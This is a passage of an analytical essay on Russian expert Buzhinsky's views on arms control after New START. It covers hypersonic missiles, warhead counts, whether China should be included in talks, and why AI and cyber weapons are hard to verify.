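Stefanovich thinks Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far been more stabilizing than not. This is plausible for Avangard, which is meant to get a retaliatory strike through missile defenses, but less plausible for Kinzhal and Zircon, two shorter-range missiles that Russia has fired at Ukraine. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv in March 2024 with two Zircons aimed at decision-making centers. Such missiles could also be aimed at the command centers of other European governments.

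The war has also cast doubt on some of the claims. Russian officials initially said Kinzhal was impossible to intercept, but Ukraine says it has intercepted it. PIR Center concedes that long-range precision weapons, including hypersonic ones, had not produced truly strategic effects in Ukraine by 2024, and says theorists may have overestimated them. It concludes that if conventional weapons prove less effective than expected, Russia may come to rely more on nuclear ones.

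### Has the race been about quality?

Russia's new weapons fit Buzhinsky's forecast, although they have arrived late and in small numbers. Cole reports that the Burevestnik cruise missile had at least 13 tests from 2016 on, with only two partial successes. An explosion during a 2019 test killed five people. The missile appears to have made its first successful long flight on October 21, 2025. In August 2026, The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) described two Russian tracking aircraft at a base on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, a possible sign of another test.

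Putin announced in November 2025 that Burevestnik and Poseidon were ready for deployment. By July 2026, he was describing putting Poseidon on combat duty as a goal Russia was still working toward, according to Sputnik (2026), another state outlet. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reported that the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon, was on sea trials in August. Specialists cited by Lenta.ru (2026) expect the first Poseidons to be on duty by the end of the decade. Nobody outside Russia has verified Avangard's claimed speed or combat readiness. Sarmat, the heavy missile meant to carry Avangard, seems to have failed four of five tests, though satellite images from November 2026 suggest it may finally be entering service. Russia also continues to test more conventional intercontinental missiles. *Russia test-fires ICBM toward Kamchatka*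 (Meduza, 2026) describes launches in May and August 2026.

Intermediate-range missiles have returned as well. PISM's *U.S. Development of Intermediate-Range Missiles after Its Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) predicted that new American missiles would take at least a few years and that Russia would use them as a pretext for expanding its own arsenal. That is roughly what happened. The US Army took a launcher for ground-based Tomahawks to the Philippines in April 2024. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and by the end of 2025 it had stationed Oreshniks in Belarus. Lanoszka's *The INF Treaty* (2019) had argued that fears of a race in Europe were overstated because of tight budgets and the military situation there. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed that situation in 2022. Miasnikov's reassurance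 has proved even less accurate. He doubted that Russia had any use for such missiles, partly because Europe depended on Russian energy.

"Multilateral" is an accurate description. Stefanovich lists hypersonic work in the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, North Korea and Iran, and notes that some of these programs seem to be pursued largely for status. It is less clear that the loss of the two treaties caused all this work. Neither treaty bound China, India or North Korea, and China built a large force of intermediate-range missiles while the INF Treaty was still in effect.

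The claim about quantity needs warhead counts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes yearly estimates, gives these figures for military stockpiles, excluding retired warheads:

| Country | January 2021 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,495 | 4,309 |
| United States | 3,800 | 3,700 |
| China | 350 | 600 |
| Total | 8,645 | 8,609 |

Buzhinsky was right about Russia and the United States over these four years. Both stockpiles shrank slightly while both governments spent heavily on new kinds of weapons. The three-country total barely changed, even though China's stockpile grew by about 70%. Buzhinsky suspected that China already had more than the 300 warheads usually attributed to it, so he might reply that part of the increase consists of older weapons that had not been counted before. But a few months after he wrote, researchers found some 300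 new missile silos under construction in satellite images. China still has only about a seventh as many warheads as Russia, so no country has added "thousands". But China is competing in numbers, and a forecast of a multilateral race has to take that into account.

The harder test for Russia and the United States began only in February 2026, when New START's limits on deployed warheads expired. Either country could now deploy more warheads without making new ones, by loading stored warheads onto missiles that carry fewer than they can hold. Having more warheads on each missile would also make striking first more attractive. Golden Dome gives Russia a reason to add warheads. If a defense can stop 100 warheads, adding 100 more is a simple response, and probably a quicker one than perfecting a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Starchak expects a race in both quality and quantity, but Russian officials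 say that a handful of exotic weapons is enough and that Russia will not be drawn into an arms race. The officials' position is close to what Buzhinsky predicted in 2021.

He does not seem to have revisited the prediction. His 2026 comments have mostly concerned the war and non-strategic nuclear weapons. In June, for instance, he told Argumenty i Fakty (2026), a Russian weekly, that Russia should answer Ukrainian attacks with heavier strikes. He wrote in his 2021 paper that he was not sure the United States would want to limit hypersonic weapons, given how many it was developing itself, and that remark still seems apt.

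## Why does he think the old form of arms control no longer fits, and what would he do instead?

If countries compete over what their weapons can do, a treaty that limits how many they own will leave much of that competition unrestricted. In his part of Buzhinskiy and Stefanovich, Buzhinsky writes that arms control is "no longer about numbers of generally similar weapons" but about the capabilities of many different systems, each of which affects the strategic balance. Citing Trenin, he says controlling all of them and verifying compliance will be enormously difficult and may be impossible.

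### Comparing unlike weapons

The old treaties counted weapons that were roughly interchangeable. An American intercontinental missile does much the same job as a Russian one, so negotiators could set a single limit for both countries. They still needed some counting conventions, which applied equally to both sides. New START, for example, counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

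Suppose Russia has 1,900 non-strategic warheads, the United States has 100 missile interceptors in orbit, and the two governments want a fair trade. Washington counts each Russian warhead as one unit and each interceptor as two. That gives Russia 1,900 units and the United States 200, so Washington asks for Russian cuts. Moscow counts each of its warheads as a tenth of a unit, because they can't reach America, and each interceptor as five. That gives Russia 190 units and the United States 500, so Moscow asks for American cuts. They agree on how many weapons each side has but disagree on how much each weapon should count, and inspections can't resolve that.

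How much of one weapon a country should trade for another also depends on what else each side has. Missile defense, for example, is more useful to a country that could also destroy most of its opponent's missiles on the ground. This is a good reason to negotiate over missile defense and conventional strike weapons together, as Buzhinsky wants, although doing so makes the negotiation much larger.

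### AI as the hard case

Verification is a separate problem, most clearly with AI. Satellites can photograph a missile silo and inspectors can visit it, but a program that searches sonar recordings for submarines is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, store anywhere and retrain the day after an inspection. An underwater drone might run seabed-mapping software this month and submarine-tracking software the next.

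Inspectors would probably need to test such a program or study its code and training data to find out what it does. Its owner would be reluctant to allow that, because an opponent who understood the system could learn to evade it. Cyber weapons are even harder to inspect, because revealing one gives the intended victim a chance to fix the flaw it exploits.

Stefanovich, in the companion paper, proposes that anything new in a negotiation should "exist in physical form", so that there is something to monitor. AI software does not meet that condition, and Buzhinsky does not propose a rule for it either. His list of subjects for the next agreement runs from missile defense to "any innovative weapons systems" and includes cyber weapons. AI would presumably fall under the last item, if the list covers it at all.

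A treaty could still affect AI indirectly by limiting the drones, sensors or satellites that a program depends on. Governments could also promise to keep AI out of launch decisions, but it would be very hard for an outsider to check whether they had kept that promise. Neither man discusses these options.

### The warheads that New START left out

The first Trump administration would extend New START only if Russia froze its nuclear holdings. According to Buzhinsky, this meant Russia would have to declare its non-strategic weapons and open them to verification. He accepts that the treaty "probably" covered 45% of the Russian arsenal and 92% of the American one, but doesn't say where the figures come from.

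For example, if the covered weapons were the 1,550 deployed warheads that the treaty allowed each country, Russia would have about 3,440 warheads in total (1,550 ÷ 0.45) and the United States about 1,685 (1,550 ÷ 0.92). About 1,890 Russian warheads and 135 American ones would then fall outside the treaty. Such a gap would explain why Washington wants a limit on all warheads.

However, the implied totals are too low, especially the American one. Here they are next to the SIPRI estimates given earlier:

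| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share covered, according to Buzhinsky | 45% | 92% |
| Total implied by 1,550 covered warheads | 3,440 | 1,685 |
| SIPRI stockpile estimate, January 2021 | 4,495 | 3,800 |
| 1,550 as a share of that estimate | 34% | 41% |
| Warheads beyond the 1,550 | 2,945 | 2,250 |

The 92% figure makes sense only if "covered" includes stored warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. New START never capped those stored warheads, so a limit on all warheads would restrict a large American reserve as well as Russia's non-strategic weapons, which would give Moscow something to gain. It would also be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to enter storage bunkers and confirm that a container held a warhead without learning its design.

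Buzhinsky replies that everyone knew from the start that these treaties covered strategic weapons, and that the two countries' non-strategic arsenals differ because they serve different purposes. Russia uses its non-strategic weapons to deter countries in its own region. He added on Говорит Москва in October 2026 that the United States has nobody to deter in North America and needs such weapons only to fill out NATO's nuclear capability. He considers it "impossible" to include them in a treaty without addressing missile defense and space-based weapons. In other words, Russia shouldn't give up an advantage unless the United States accepts limits on its own advantages.

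The Russian government argues along similar lines. Andrei Belousov, a Foreign Ministry envoy, told the state broadcaster RT (2026) that Russia had cut its non-strategic nuclear arsenal by three quarters under initiatives of the early 1990s and moved what remained to central storage. He said the United States had meanwhile kept nuclear weapons in Europe and pursued missile defense and prompt global strike.

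The linkage is reasonable as a bargaining position, but calling the weapons "regional" understates their relevance to Washington, because they can reach allies that the United States has promised to defend. Trenin wrote in January 2021 that each government feared the other would use a tactical nuclear weapon first, to secure a conventional military success and force the other side to accept defeat. A war between them could start that way without either side trying to destroy the other's strategic arsenal.

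### Why he would leave China out

Buzhinsky gives four arguments against a three-way treaty with China.

1. Multilateral deterrence doesn't exist, because each nuclear state has its own opponents to deter. A treaty that includes China would have to include India, which would then require Pakistan, and so on.
2. Talks among all seven "confirmed" nuclear states would require the others to recognize India and Pakistan as nuclear states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which doesn't currently do so.
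3. The United States and Russia hold 92% of the world's nuclear weapons, so they can't expect others to reduce until they have made deep cuts themselves. (This 92% has nothing to do with the share of American weapons covered by New START.)
4. The two countries have declared and verified their holdings. Nobody has verified the British, French or Chinese numbers, India and Pakistan don't declare theirs, and Israel neither confirms nor denies having any.

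The American reply is that a treaty with Russia alone ignores China's growing arsenal. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, call China a third nuclear superpower, projected to reach 1,500 warheads by 2035, and conclude that the bilateral framework is structurally inadequate. If the United States must deter both Russia and China with one arsenal, a limit designed for Russia alone may start to seem too low.

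Buzhinsky's first argument also supports this reply. He said on Говорит Москва that the Americans have to deter Russia, China, India and Pakistan, while Russia has to deter the Americans, French and British. These overlapping relationships make a treaty harder to negotiate, but they are also why two countries can't settle the matter alone. His fourth argument has a similar weakness. As he points out, Washington and Moscow know so much about each other's arsenals because they signed treaties, so China's secrecy could equally be a reason to start talks.

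The third argument, which China also makes, is much stronger. In the first October interview, he called the Chinese position "logically impeccable" and put the American and Russian share of the world's nuclear weapons at 93%. In the second, he said that treaties are made between equals, and that a multilateral agreement among countries whose arsenals differ in number and quality is unrealistic.

Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. If Washington insists on a limit equal to Russia's and China's combined, and Moscow insists on a limit equal to Washington's, both demands can be met only if China's limit is zero. Any treaty that allows China weapons would therefore require Washington or Moscow to accept a lower limit than it demands.

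Countries have sometimes done that. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five countries at unequal levels, allowing Japan three tons for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. It held for more than a decade before Japan, which resented the ratio, withdrew. Russia and the United States also don't meet the condition of equality "in quality" if their arsenals are as differently composed as Buzhinsky says. If he still thinks the two can make a treaty, he must mean something looser than equality, such as a comparable ability to retaliate.

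Stefanovich is more open to a three-way arrangement. He agrees that hardly any country would accept a treaty that made it inferior, and he thinks Moscow and Washington probably have to succeed first before anything wider is possible. But he suggests that the three countries might agree to limit the number of missiles or launch platforms each keeps in a given part of the world, whatever warheads they carry. A regional limit would let China negotiate over the weapons nearest to it without first accepting a lower global total.

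### A treaty, with less formal arrangements around it

Buzhinsky still urges Russia and the US to explore a bilateral, legally binding and comprehensive successor treaty to New START, possibly with "separate, less formal arrangements" alongside it. He doesn't say which subjects the treaty should cover and which should be left to the less formal arrangements. Cyber operations, space and new weapons that are hard to inspect would be natural candidates for the latter.

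He thinks the problem of Poseidon and Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile, is "solvable" through trade-offs. He doesn't say what Russia should get in return, but his optimism is plausible. Both are physical weapons that exist in small numbers, and Poseidon needs a specially designed submarine, so a treaty could count them much as it counts missiles.

Stefanovich's paper differs importantly from Buzhinsky's. Stefanovich argues that limits can be quantitative or geographical but "cannot be qualitative", and that a general treaty covering every concern is improbable, if not impossible. He would start by writing down where the two countries already deploy their weapons, paying special attention to fast, precise long-range missiles. After keeping to these limits for a while, the two countries could move on to reductions.

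Buzhinsky says that capabilities matter most, and Stefanovich says that governments can limit only numbers and places. If both are right, even a good treaty would do little to slow the race to improve weapons, but it could still reduce the danger. For example, a limit on missiles within a short flight of Moscow would lengthen warning time without any agreement about how the missiles work. Limits on location would do much less about software, which can be useful from anywhere.

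Until a treaty is possible, Buzhinsky recommends discussions among experts and, again citing Trenin, restraint and transparency. To him, restraint means avoiding anything deterrence does not require, such as surprise major exercises, which can lead to accidents and escalation.

Unilateral restraint has a mixed record. Stefanovich notes that the presidential initiatives of the early 1990s led to large cuts in nuclear stockpiles without verification, partly because the weapons no longer had a mission or the governments lacked money to maintain them. He also held up Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles as a model, but Moscow abandoned it in 2025. Governments can make or withdraw such promises quickly because they don't require a treaty.

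Buzhinsky wants nuclear powers to show that they can retaliate and that they intend to keep the peace, without revealing so much that they weaken deterrence. This requires a country to tell its opponent how many submarines or mobile missiles it has, but not where they are. Better sensors and AI could make this harder, because a program may be able to work out a location by combining details that are harmless separately.

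He expects expert discussions to achieve less than a treaty, but says they could reduce misperception even if they don't produce restraint. Trenin is more pessimistic in his 2021 paper. He writes that formal treaties are becoming "a thing of the past" and puts more weight on communication between the two militaries, modeled on the channel Russian and American forces used to avoid clashes in Syria. But he also warns that, in a serious crisis, each side may treat the other's messages as disinformation.

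The talks also need both countries to take part. *Strategic Stability in a Changing Euro-Atlantic Security Environment* (2026), from the Center for the Study of the Presidency and Congress, describes a roundtable on US–Russia strategic stability that a Washington think tank held in September 2026. The group included people from NATO allies and partners, industry, universities and government, but the description doesn't mention any Russians.

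### The statements he did and didn't sign

Buzhinsky has taken part in the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, an informal network of current and former officials and experts. The group issued a statement on cyber threats in February 2019, and NTI's *Support for Cooperation among Governments to Address Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons* lists "E. Buzhinskiy" among its signatories.

The statement, which doesn't mention AI, warns that even an unintentional intrusion into a nuclear weapons system could cause a crisis if the victim took it for the first stage of an attack on its deterrent. It calls for US–Russia talks and cooperation on early warning, and gives a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons systems as an example of a possible norm.

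Later statements from the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group address cyber threats, AI and space. *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025) says that cyber threats and AI have compounded the nuclear risk. *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) warns about AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making. Both recommend "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. *Support for Space Security and Stability* (2026) asks governments to start a dialogue on preventing conflict in space.

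Buzhinsky is on none of these three lists, so the listed people's views on AI aren't evidence of his own. His absence doesn't imply that he disagrees with them, either. Igor Ivanov, the former Russian foreign minister who co-convened the group in 2019, is also missing, which suggests that the absences had more to do with Russia's break with the West after 2022 than with the content.

Fail-safe reviews avoid the verification problem because a government can examine its own software without showing it to anyone. It benefits from finding a fault whether or not its opponent does the same. The reviews fit well with Buzhinsky's case for unilateral restraint, although he hasn't endorsed them. But they wouldn't protect against an opponent using AI to find submarines.

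### From New START's expiry to December 2026

Trenin correctly predicted in January 2021 that a five-year extension of New START would hardly be long enough to negotiate a replacement. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Moscow had proposed keeping the limits for another year, but Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). Some American politicians argued that an extension would have hindered a response to China's build-up.

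Buzhinsky blames Washington for the lack of a new treaty. In the first October interview, he said that Russia had been ready to negotiate but that the Americans still insisted on the conditions from Trump's first term, China's participation and a count of all warheads. The interview, as published, doesn't mention Russia's suspension of New START. Moscow's readiness was also conditional. In June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov acknowledged American signals about possible bilateral discussions but wanted US policy toward Russia to change before a full dialogue could resume, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported.

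On November 19, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) notes that the leaders of the five recognized nuclear powers had made the same pledge about nuclear war in January 2022, 52 days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

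The next day, Ryabkov told reporters that the summit might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to RIA Novosti (2026), a state news agency. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, reported that he also thought it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone now that new kinds of arms exist. Buzhinsky had made much the same point almost six years earlier.
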